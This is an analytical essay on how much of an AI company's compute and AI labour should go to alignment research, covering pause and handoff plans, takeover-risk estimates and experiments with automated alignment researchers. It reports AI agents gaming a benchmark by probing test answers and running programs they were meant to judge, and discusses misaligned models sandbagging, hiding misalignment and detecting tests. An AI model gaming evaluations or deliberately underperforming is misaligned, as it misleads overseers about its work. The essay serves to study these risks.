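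The plan works only if people can see the window coming and it lasts at least six months to a year without a drastic slowdown. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises Cotra's expectation as "perhaps a year or less". If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. Cotra would much prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years, with capability rising gradually rather than stopping and then jumping.

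Carlsmith calls the same period a "sweet spot" and doubts that people can count on it. AI might already be able to disempower humanity by the time it is useful enough to help, rapid progress might make the period too short, or developers might fail to get good safety work out of AI that is capable of it. Developers can extend the period by improving security and monitoring, which raises the level of ability that AI would need to overpower them.

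Cotra's greatest doubt is whether companies will actually redirect their AI labour to safety. She fears that a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 brilliant people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety, because competition would be most intense at that point. In July 2026, Anthropic devoted 12 percent of its AI-driven research compute to safety, far above that 0.1 percent, but it has not promised to maintain that share.

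Abilities might also arrive in the wrong order. AI could be very good at making its successors learn efficiently but poor at everything else. People would then know the window was open but be unable to use it. Cotra worries about this less for alignment research than for moral philosophy or policy. Theoretical work has a different problem, because its steps may have to happen in sequence. If a solution takes four insights, each building on the last, a hundred agents can search for each one together but must still find them in order.

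A misaligned AI might also do poor work on purpose. Wiblin suggested that this was worst for alignment research, since people would be asking AI to align itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that hoped to threaten people with a bioweapon one day would have just as much reason to do a bad job on biodefence. She is fairly optimistic that developers can get useful work from untrusted early systems by restricting and checking what those systems do.

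Cotra's timetable may already be too slow. She expected AI to surpass the best human experts at remote work in the early 2030s. A year after the interview, Christiano expects AI to begin automating AI research and greatly speed up progress within a year or two. Carlsmith sees some reason to save the sharpest slowdown for the window when AI labour can make the most of each extra month. But he thinks people will be right to doubt companies that race until then and promise to slow down at the last moment.

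### When is the last unit worth it?

The four premises show that alignment research should get more effort. Showing that it should get all the redirectable effort also requires comparing the least valuable alignment project with the most valuable alternative.

Let a be the share of the redirectable pool that goes to alignment research and supporting work. V(a) is the value of giving alignment that share, and W(1 − a) is the value of putting the rest to other uses. The best split makes V(a) + W(1 − a) as large as possible. Moving a little more into alignment is worthwhile as long as V′(a), the value of the next unit there, exceeds W′(1 − a), the value of the unit that other uses lose. Full allocation is best only if this is still worthwhile, or at least costs nothing, for the very last unit:

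V′(1) ≥ W′(0)

Putting all redirectable effort into alignment is best only if the last unit of effort spent on alignment is worth at least as much as the first unit spent on anything else. If each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, both for alignment and for other uses, this condition is also sufficient. It is hard to meet because the last unit would normally go to the weakest alignment project, while the first unit spent elsewhere would go to the best alternative.

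For example, suppose V = 10√a, so that each addition to alignment helps less than the one before, and W = b(1 − a), so that every unit put to other uses is worth b. The next unit of alignment is then worth 5/√a. Setting this equal to b gives a best share of 25/b², capped at 100 percent.

| Value of other uses (b) | Best share for alignment | Total value at the best share | Total value at full allocation |
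|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 69% | 10.2 | 10 |
| 7 | 51% | 10.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 25% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 6% | 21.3 | 10 |

When b is 10, putting the whole pool into alignment produces no more value than putting none of it there, even though alignment research is very valuable in both cases. When b is 6, the best share for alignment is well below 100 percent, but moving the whole pool loses less than 2 percent of the total value. A company close to the threshold loses little by erring on the side of alignment.

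Irreversibility and the lag behind capability are reasons to think V is large. If they double the value of every unit of alignment research, full allocation becomes best for any b up to 10 instead of 5. If other uses can wait, that is a reason to think b is small. But b includes more than lost profit. For example, AI labour could perhaps prevent a pandemic, and that use may not be able to wait.

### Why a small pool is different from a whole company

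If a company put everything into alignment, the first unit of resources moved to anything else would be very valuable. It might pay the electricity bill or keep the most important customers, whose payments fund the research. The last unit spent on alignment would go to a project that nobody had thought worth doing when alignment had 90 percent of the company, so it would almost certainly be worth less than the first unit spent elsewhere.

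If the redirectable pool is small, say 10 percent of all compute, the 85 percent that stays in other uses already covers the most valuable of them. Using a unit of the pool for anything other than alignment would only serve a few more customers or support one more capability experiment. Alignment starts at 5 percent, so the whole pool would raise its share to 15 percent, and many good projects may still lack compute at that level.

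Suppose that the value of alignment research grows with the square root of its share of the company's total compute, and that the value of all other work grows the same way but counts for twice as much. The best share for alignment is then 20 percent. The company can reach only 15 percent this year, so it should move all its redirectable compute into alignment, even though it values other work more highly. If other work counted for three times as much, the best share would be 10 percent, and the company should move only half of the redirectable compute. On these assumptions, it should never put all its compute into alignment, whatever the weights, because moving the last small amount to other work would always add more value than it lost.

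To favour putting all of a small pool into alignment, someone therefore only has to believe that the right overall share for alignment is at least as large as the share the company can reach in the period. They needn't believe that alignment matters more than everything else the company does. Whether the condition holds can change from one year to the next. If the right share stayed at 20 percent and the company, having reached 15 percent, could move another 10 points the following year, it should move only 5.

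## What conditions would a full allocation require?

A company that moves 10 percent of its compute into alignment for a year needs few other conditions to hold. It keeps its customers and most of its capability research, and it can reverse the move if the results disappoint. A full allocation depends on much more as the redirectable pool grows towards the whole company. The company needs time before a rival catches up, and leaders willing to use that time. It needs useful work to put the resources into, and AI agents that people can trust or check to do that work. Meanwhile, it must keep paying for its compute, run its existing models without undue danger, and know when to stop.

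Seven conditions are a lot to meet at once. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's April 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions, since the plan fails if any one of them does. If eight independent conditions each had a 90 percent chance of holding, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all of them held. A full allocation is less likely to fail completely, because for most of its conditions, the company can respond to a failure by redirecting less effort or redirecting it for a shorter time. The worst failure would be AI workers that can't be trusted, because the company may not notice it.

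### Enough lead, or an agreement with rivals

A company's lead is how long it could stop improving its AI before a rival caught up. A company that puts everything into alignment uses up its lead. If a less careful rival then builds dangerous AI first, the company's research helps only if that rival adopts it.

How quickly a leading company loses its lead depends on how much capability research it gives up. Suppose rivals advance at a steady pace and the leader at a fraction s of that pace. The leader loses 1 − s months of lead every month, so a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months. If progress is proportional to compute, the example company that cut capability research from 50 to 40 percent of its compute would advance at about 0.8 of its old pace, and a three-month lead would last 15 months. If the company stopped capability research, the lead would last three months.

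Leads are hard to measure. A rival's released models don't show what it has in-house, and the gap between two companies while both are racing doesn't reliably predict what would happen if one stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If so, slowing frontier development in the US would slow China too, and the American lead over China is longer than it looks. The same can't be assumed of two American companies with similar resources and their own ideas.

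An agreement could replace the lead. In *AI 2040*, released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026), the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo says inspectors could check such a deal because about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects run openly.

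But if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when it stopped. Kokotajlo's team therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. The team puts the chance of anything like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. At those odds, a company can push for an agreement but can't plan on one.

### Leaders willing to bear the cost

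Extra time doesn't help alignment if the people in charge would rather use it to extend their lead. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a developer that cares about the risks but is short of time from one that cares much less but where worried staff have some influence. The first kind of developer may have good reasons to give alignment only part of its resources. At the second kind, alignment's share mostly reflects how much the worried staff could negotiate.

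We can judge which kind of company leaders run by what they give up. A safety team that uses 5 percent of the compute and never delays a product could exist at either kind. A delay that requires a sacrifice is better evidence, and Amodei's postponement of a pretraining run is a modest example. But a six-week delay while the company can still keep its lead doesn't show what its leaders would do if a rival were a month behind and far more money were at stake.

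If the leaders are unwilling, very little is left to allocate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines this case in *Ten people on the inside*, where ten employees of an AI company are seriously worried about catastrophic misalignment and the company as a whole is not. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect about 1 percent of the compute. Shlegeris puts their share at 3 percent because some of what they want, such as monitoring how the company uses its own AI, is easy to justify for other reasons. Even that looks generous, given that Anthropic, which cares a good deal about safety, gives safety research something like 4 percent of its total compute.

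A team in that position will probably do better asking for chips than for delays, because capability researchers resent a late release more than a slightly smaller budget. But the company may then point to the team as proof of its caution and change nothing else.

### How much effort Greenblatt's plans allow

Time and willingness vary together. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much of each there is, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. The last column of this table is a rough inference from the time and willingness in each plan, not Greenblatt's estimate.

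| Plan | Who acts | Time bought for safety | Share of research effort it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through an international agreement | About 10 years | Nearly all, for years if necessary |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Nearly all for a year or more, or about half for twice as long |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Nearly all, but only for some months |
| D | A small team inside a mostly unwilling company | Almost none | Perhaps 1 to 3 percent |

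Under Plan A, governments could hold every developer at the same level while researchers worked on alignment, so fear of falling behind would no longer be a reason to continue capability research. Companies still wouldn't devote all their compute to alignment, because customers would go on using the models. One of Kokotajlo's nearer-term proposals would reserve 80 percent of compute for customers, so even a company that devoted all its research to safety would use a fifth of its compute for that research.

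Alignment's share under Plan B is harder to estimate because the government has to hold off foreign rivals throughout. In *AI 2040*'s version, as Mowshowitz describes it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the United States tries to gain time by sabotaging other countries' projects. With a two-year lead, a developer could stop capability research for two years or run it at half speed for four. Either would give alignment much more than its current share, unless the government wants the freed compute for its contest with rivals.

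In Plan C, the company has only its own lead to use, which allows a full allocation of research effort for a few months, so the choice of months matters a great deal. Greenblatt expects the period to end with a fast and possibly "janky" handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. Plan D doesn't allow a real full allocation, though a small team can still try to get safety research out of the company's models and prepare for a handoff that might go well.

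There is also a Plan E, in which hardly anyone inside a company is trying and the best use of effort is to create more political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, but the gap is large enough that moving to a better plan could be worth more than improving the allocation within one. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which rely on the staff and leaders of AI companies. So anyone arguing for a full allocation should mainly have in mind a company with months to spend.

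### Useful work, and AI workers that people can trust or check

Even a willing company with a long lead gains little from extra resources if it has no useful alignment research to use them for. To find out, it can check whether its lowest-priority projects were waiting for compute and whether anyone used the last batch of results. If agents are mostly repeating experiments whose answers nobody doubts, more chips won't help until someone has a better idea.

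The work also has to be right, which is harder to establish when AI does most of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers the favourable case, the experiment in which agents trained a model out of common faults such as deception. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The effort was unequal, since the humans offered one-shot ideas while the agents could keep improving theirs against the tests. But the result matters here because the agents could improve in this way. When a company can judge methods by a benchmark fixed in advance, it can turn more compute into more progress without having to trust the agents' opinion of their own work.

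Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a system is safe, even if none of them attempts sabotage. Training and selection remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may be unlike human errors, or occur in arguments that no human can follow. Even when individual results are sound, the agents can reach an overconfident conclusion by combining them badly.

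A company could test its agents' competence at alignment research and AI strategy before relying on them. It could ask them to rediscover alignment results that researchers have kept unpublished, or give them only what people knew in 2005 and see whether they reach ideas about AI strategy that hold up today. Because such tests use questions with known answers, people would still have to judge whether the agents' competence carries over to unsolved ones.

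In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt suggests aiming for AIs whose research ability and judgement match those of the top human experts. He recognises that those experts disagree sharply about what to do, but guesses that their level would be enough, since the AIs could pursue many approaches in parallel and use evidence to settle some of the disputes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects that humans and AIs working together will converge on wrong answers. He thinks an honest AI researcher would probably tell people to abandon anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen.

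In a reply to readers, one of *AI 2040: Plan A*'s authors agrees that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on this condition at present, because deciding whether to trust a superhuman system depends on work that benchmarks can't score.

If the company can't trust or check its agents, it should use them only for measurable tasks and let the rest of the work go only as fast as human researchers can do it. This limits how much compute alignment research can use. Exceeding that limit would waste compute, and it could also produce a large body of mistaken research that leads the company to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back.

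### Income, and existing models that are safe to run

Chips cost money whether they are used to train models, study them or serve customers. Anthropic would owe most of its planned computing spending even if it didn't use the capacity, so a company in its position couldn't avoid most of that spending by switching chips off during a pause. Its finance staff can check this condition with simple arithmetic if they know how long the pause will last. For example, a company that spends 10 units of money a month, earns 6 from customers and has 24 in reserve can last six months. If its income falls by one unit each month because customers leave for rivals' newer models, it can last a little over four.

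The income condition is therefore much easier to meet under an agreement, because if every developer stops at the same level, customers have no better model to switch to. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its current abilities would still change the world about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years, so demand should hold up. A company that stops alone would need patient investors, government support, or some continued capability research to protect its sales. If none of those is available, it should plan a shorter or smaller redirection than its lead alone would allow.

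The models already in use must also be safe enough to keep running. During a pause in development, the company and its customers would still be using AI agents. If those agents are breaking into other firms' systems, the company first has to restrain, repair or withdraw them. Monitoring and repair count as supporting work, so the company could still call its allocation full, but it would be spending the time on its present models rather than on superhuman ones. Withdrawing a model could also remove the AI labour the plan relies on.

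Incident records and tests give some idea of whether the danger is tolerable, though tests are weaker evidence for models that can detect when they are being tested. Kokotajlo notes that a very capable misaligned model might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. A year without incidents is therefore consistent with safe models and also with misaligned models that are hiding it. If a company catches a model seriously deceiving it, it should at least reconsider how it uses that model and tell the public. The discovery may also be the best evidence anyone could offer for an agreement with rivals.

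### A plan for a leader with a few months to spare

The alignment supplement to *AI 2040*, by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, describes what a responsible company might do if it only partly met these conditions. In a reply to readers of *AI 2040: Plan A*, an author notes that this roadmap assumes much less lead time than Plan A. It is written for Plan C, in which the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead and its executives would slow down for several months but still lean towards continuing. Greenblatt and Larsen regard the roadmap as a very rough draft, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it.

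The company first prepares. This phase is already under way and lasts until AI can more than triple the pace of the company's research labour, or do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. The company then keeps building stronger models but also uses AI labour for safety, both to improve methods for aligning and checking models and to buy time, for instance by helping governments to verify an agreement. It pauses when its models are capable enough that they could take over AI development and the related safety work if they were also aligned. The company uses the pause to make the models trustworthy, so they don't have to be trustworthy when it begins, and then hands the work over to them.

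Greenblatt and Larsen delay the full turn to safety because a month of pausing buys more once AI can do more of the research. In one of Greenblatt's estimates, AI speeds up safety research by the 0.6th power of the amount by which it speeds up AI research as a whole:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

The exponent is below 1 because safety research is harder to check and its questions are less well understood. When AI triples the pace of AI research, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast, so a three-month pause yields about six months of work at the old pace. At a 15-fold speed-up, it would yield about 15 months. Larsen estimates, with great uncertainty, that the speed-up at the time of the pause will be between 5 and 100 times. By the same formula, three months would then yield 8 to 48 months of work, although Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind at the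 upper end. Researchers would also be studying models closer to the ones they need to align.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit the benefit of waiting even longer, because people would have to hold back smarter AIs until they had worked out whether the research was correct. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt likewise argues that if humans need a few months to make a handoff safe, it matters little whether the AI they hand off to works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do. More capable AI is also harder to align and more dangerous if it turns out to be deceiving people. He therefore wants companies to hand off to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed.

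The plan depends on the danger being fairly low until the pause. If people couldn't keep control of AI as capable as it would be by then, the company should stop sooner, even though each month of the pause would then produce less research. A company with a long lead can also stop sooner. Poor security is another reason to do so: if rivals in China advance mainly by taking American models and methods, America could move at the pace China could manage by itself and lose almost none of its lead.

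Even if all of this is right, the pause may be too short, in which case the roadmap would only make the best of an inadequate lead. Kokotajlo thinks aligning superintelligence will probably take more than a year with expert AI help, because developers may have to halt several times and even restart training with a different design. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did the research alone.

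The roadmap also amounts to only a partial allocation over the whole period. Suppose a company gives safety 10 percent of its research effort for two years, then all of it during a five-month pause, when the allocation matters most. Safety's average share over the 29 months is about 26 percent.

### Why the leader keeps some of its lead

A company with a six-month lead shouldn't pause for all six months, because it will need some of that lead after the handoff. Its AIs will then have to align their own successors while staying ahead of rivals who may skip that work. Greenblatt describes this extra effort as a tax, measured as a fraction t of the effort that goes into capability. If a racing rival would need T months to get from handoff-level AI to AI strong enough to make the situation secure, the company doing the alignment work would need T(1 + t) months, so it must still be at least tT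 months ahead at the handoff.

With T at two months and a tax of 50 percent, the reserve would be one month. Greenblatt's example of a small or moderate lead is also one month, and he tentatively gives well-prepared AIs with that lead a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. But he also allows that the tax could be ten times the capability effort, which would make the reserve 20 months, longer than any lead in the roadmap. The AIs would then have to gain time another way, such as by negotiating with rivals or giving them alignment methods that take little effort.

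Nobody will know the tax in advance. Each week that humans spend preparing the first AIs to take over from them makes a bad start less likely but leaves those AIs one less week to work. Most of the lead should probably go into this preparation, because a badly aligned AI could use the time held in reserve for its own ends. Greenblatt and Larsen also plan to spend most, but not all, of the lead before the handoff.

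### Knowing when to stop

How long a pause should last depends on whether it rests on an agreement or on one company's short lead. Under Plan A, which has an agreement, Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. A company in Plan C can't do that because it has only a short lead. It should keep pausing as long as another week lowers the risk of a bad handoff by more than it raises the risk from rivals. For example, it should wait if another week of research would cut the first risk by 2 percentage points and raise the second by half a point. Once those figures are reversed, it should hand off to its AIs, provided it has kept enough of its lead for them to use.

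Greenblatt's "indifference point" is the moment when handing off becomes as good as the alternatives. He warns that handing off even then might be extremely risky, because the alternatives get worse as time runs out. A company following the rule could therefore hand off to a model it doesn't trust. Evidence may also conflict, as when a company sees signs that its AI is deceptive, a reason to pause for longer, but learns that a rival is moving fast, a reason to end the pause.

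People outside the company can tell whether it has a rule by asking what evidence would end the pause and who would judge that evidence. The company should settle both questions before the pause starts, when nobody yet knows which result will suit it. Amodei's promise to extend Anthropic's delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory partly meets this standard, but much depends on who decides what is satisfactory.

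Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to proceed without such a rule. They predict that companies will keep building stronger models but delay a deliberate handoff because they mistakenly want to keep humans involved. Eventually people would be too slow to follow what the AIs are doing, and humans would have handed over control without choosing the moment or preparing for it. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Greenblatt also worries that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep scaling. The roadmap could be abused in this way, since it has the leader keep going now and pause later.

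### Letting a rival overtake

A leading company could give up its lead instead of rationing it. It would stop advancing, put everything into safety and preparation for a handoff, and let a rival pass it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this option "self-immolation" in the roadmap. Of the options they consider, it is the closest to a full allocation by a whole company.

They see two practical benefits. The company could pass its methods on to whoever does eventually hand off to AI, and the sacrifice would show governments and competitors that it meant its warnings, because nobody gives up first place in the world's most valuable industry for publicity. They also think it quite plausible that people will look back on this as the obviously right choice, much as they now admire those who refused to take part in an atrocity knowing that others would replace them.

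However, rivals might fail to apply the methods properly. Greenblatt and Larsen caution that this argument may be self-serving, because it gives every leader a reason to trust only itself. The argument's strength depends partly on how much the methods cost. Even a rival in a hurry has reason to use cheap methods, but it will probably ignore them if they double the cost of each model. A leader considering this option should therefore work on making its methods cheap before it gives up its lead.

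In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led safety work at Anthropic, gave another reason to stay in front: the company's ability to do safety research depends largely on having frontier technology. He thought staying close to the frontier was perhaps the top priority before transformative AI, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. A company that fell behind might pay to use its rivals' public models, but it would have no right to study their training or to see models they kept in-house. Its income would probably shrink too, leaving it less compute for safety.

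Greenblatt and Larsen consider the option very unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. That doesn't show that the executives are right. The case for giving up the lead is strongest when the next company is about as careful as the leader and willing to use the leader's methods. It is weakest when the next company is reckless, because the leader would then be giving up its influence over the most dangerous models to do research that the developer of those models may never read.

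## Could a partial allocation do as well?

A company has to meet several demanding conditions to put all its redirectable resources into alignment, so it would help to know whether a smaller share could achieve as much. It might if alignment researchers can't use the rest now, either because their work has to happen in a certain order or because people can't keep up with the results. It might also be enough if AI researchers keep improving, so that the same share of compute produces more research each year and the rest isn't needed.

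Both claims are stronger than the claim that a partial allocation is a better use of effort. A company could reasonably stop at half its pool because it had a better use for the other half, even though more alignment research would have made its models safer. A partial allocation does as well as a full one only if the models end up about as safe.

### Diminishing returns on Gan's learning curve

The most familiar reason to move only part of the pool is that researchers do the best projects first, and each later one adds less. Gan's model gives a way to see how much this matters. Gan assumes that a company learns how to make AI safe at a speed y that depends on s, the percentage of its compute that goes to safety research:

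y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5)

At the starting share of 5 percent, y is 1. Of this, 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying models already in use. The other 0.5 depends on safety compute and has diminishing returns, since the company must quadruple that compute to double this part.

In this model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Each month adds 0.0861 × y units of knowledge, and S units multiply all later hazard by e^(−S), so a year of work multiplies it by e^(−12 × 0.0861 × y). The last column below shows the resulting probability of a later catastrophe, assuming it would be 75 percent if the company learned nothing that year.

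| Safety's share of compute | Learning speed y | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of a later catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.36 | 39% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.29 | 33% |
| 15% | 1.37 | 0.24 | 29% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.21 | 25% |
| 50% | 2.08 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 0.06 | 8% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the learning curve. Gan chose 0.0861 to fit a judgement by the AI Futures Project about how much a slower, more careful regime would lower the risk. Gan studies only safety shares between 5 and 70 percent, so the last row applies the formula outside its intended range.

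Diminishing returns alone don't make a partial allocation as good as a full one. The example company from earlier starts at 5 percent and can move 10 points. If it moves half of them, a year's work multiplies later hazard by 0.29, and if it moves all of them, by 0.24. The first 5 points cut later hazard by 19 percent, and the next 5 cut what remains by another 15 percent. Raising alignment's share from 50 to 100 percent would still roughly halve the remaining hazard, if the formula held that far out.

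A partial allocation would do as well if there were a hard ceiling on useful work. If nobody could use safety research beyond a 10 percent share, y would stay at 1.21 however much compute the company added, so moving half the pool would achieve exactly as much as moving all of it. A partial allocation would also do almost as well if compute hardly mattered. Suppose nine tenths of the learning at the starting share, rather than half, needed no dedicated compute. Moving half the pool would then multiply later hazard by 0.34 and moving all of it by 0.33. These results are close only because neither is much better than the 0.36 the company gets by moving nothing.

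The same arithmetic applies to a current proposal for a partial shift. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that slows down, capability research loses roughly 45 percentage points of compute, and most of them go to customers. Other research, which includes safety, gets only 7 of those points and rises from 4 to 11 percent. If all of the other research is safety research, Gan's curve gives 0.28 for a year at 11 percent, compared with 0.12 if safety research had received all 45 points. The proposal may still be right, because customers benefit from their share and safety researchers might be unable to use so much compute, but diminishing returns don't justify it.

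### Work that has to happen in order

Some research steps can't start until others finish. If a fraction f of a project consists of such steps, and n times the resources shorten only the rest, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

f + (1 − f) / n

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the work in a 12-month project is strictly sequential, redirecting half of the example company's pool would double its safety compute and cut the project to 7.2 months. Redirecting the whole pool would triple the compute and cut the project to 5.6 months, still a useful gain. If four fifths of the work is sequential, the project would take 10.8 months with half the pool and 10.4 with all of it, so the second half would save less than two weeks.

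Nobody knows the right value of f for alignment, and it surely differs between projects. Testing a thousand prompts on a finished model is almost entirely parallel, but finding out whether a change in training still works after six more months of training isn't. OpenAI describes its research as a loop in which people have to test improvements at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and build the successful ideas into a core training run. A problem at any step can delay the whole loop.

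Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described such a queue to Wiblin in a December 2025 interview. Google has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for Gemini. Shah guesses that those weights must meet about a hundred requirements. For example, the model must follow instructions, speak many languages, run fast and refuse dangerous requests. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the other requirements. Shah says his team knows many ways to make Gemini safer but can only work on a few at a time. He now needs engineers who can get an obvious improvement into the model more than he needs researchers who can find the ideal one.

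This is close to a hard limit, and extra chips would do little to raise it. But it applies only to changes in the main model. Shah says that filters outside the model are much easier to update, and researchers can study other models, or copies of the main one, without joining the queue. Capability changes presumably wait in the same queue, so managers could make room for more safety changes by letting fewer capability changes through. Part of the limit is therefore a choice about priorities, and redirecting engineers would help more than redirecting chips.

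More resources can still shorten each sequential step, because many agents can search for the next insight together. Where progress is limited because the steps must be done in order, alignment researchers need time more than compute. That would be a good reason to slow capability research rather than leave it alone.

### What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

Arguments about ceilings would matter less if agents could already turn compute into alignment results, and an experiment on one well-defined problem suggests that they sometimes can. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This setup represents humans supervising future AI that is smarter than they are.

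The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's answers, and the best score is what the same model reaches if trained on correct answers instead. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the best score is 80 percent, and a new method brings the student to 75 percent, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

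For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, thinking of ideas, running experiments and posting their findings to a shared forum. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favored the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, and they were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. But a company deciding how to allocate its compute cares about results per dollar, and by that measure the agents did very well.

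Their methods worked less well on other tasks. The agents had worked on predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but 0.47 in coding, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding model worse. The researchers then tried an idea that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the test models, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out what the model knew. By contrast, the best method from Anthropic's experiment on common faults did work on a larger model.

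The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't foreseen any of this. Limiting the number of submissions stopped it only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

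These results are mixed on whether a company should commit part or all of its pool. On small models, nine agents got most of the way to a perfect score for less than the price of a used car, so a small share of compute would be enough for a great deal of such work. But testing a method on a frontier model is expensive, and the one idea tried on Sonnet 4 failed. A company with more safety compute could have tried twenty.

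### Are ideas or reviewers the limit?

People inside AI companies don't seem to think they are short of ideas. Wen and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them", and Shah also says his team has plenty. But in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, Leike expected that machine learning in general would learn to design and run experiments without any special effort from alignment researchers. People like him would then need to automate the choice of what to investigate.

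The first half of that forecast has held up well. On the second half, Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning is still only a tiny part of the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. In an April 2026 interview (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, The Transcript Desk), Jakub Pachocki said that he didn't expect any system that year to respond usefully to "Go solve alignment" and that people would still have to supply specific ideas.

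In the nine-agent experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying tools that look inside a model or giving more weight to some training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best result fell from more than four times the human baseline to a little under three times. Results were much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because the list repeated the same few approaches. Adding agents that all think alike is therefore a poor use of compute. But a sentence or two of human advice per agent fixed the problem, and a company could supply that for many more than nine agents.

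Reviewing results takes longer. At the time of the study, Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' solutions, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. If 30 researchers each checked two projects of this kind a week, they would review about 3,000 a year. Those projects would fully occupy the reviewers but, at $18,000 each, would cost only $56 million. That is about a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's planned computing spending, which averages about $52 billion a year.

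If the company spent 10 percent on the same number of projects, each would cost about $1.7 million, more than 90 times the original amount. Alignment research on frontier models could easily be that expensive. Researchers might train several versions of a large model with different methods, continue training each to see whether its good behaviour lasts, and repeat everything to rule out chance. Such projects would also produce evidence that small experiments can't. So a shortage of reviewers limits the number of projects more than it limits the compute each can use, and a company with a large pool should probably run fewer, bigger experiments. OpenAI already budgets for capability research this way. Pachocki said in the same interview that it reserves a large block of compute for its most scalable methods, because a company can easily spread itself too thin across small improvements.

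Some alignment work does stay small however large its budget, so the share of compute it can use falls as total compute grows. If reviewers can keep up with agents using 10 percent of a company's compute today, and total compute doubles every six months, the same reviewers can keep up with only 5 percent in six months and 2.5 percent in a year. The company would have to find more reviewers or make reviewing faster, and it can do both with redirectable resources. AI agents can repeat an experiment on fresh data or search for signs of cheating before a person reviews it. Staff moved from capability research can review results once they learn what to look for, so a company whose alignment agents are waiting for reviewers has a reason to redirect people as well as compute.

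AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the agents they check, so people can't hand over all of the reviewing. Wen and colleagues think the limit on alignment research is already shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without finding a way to cheat. OpenAI expects the same pattern in AI research generally, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time and holding back progress. It says compute is another limit and may matter more as the others ease.

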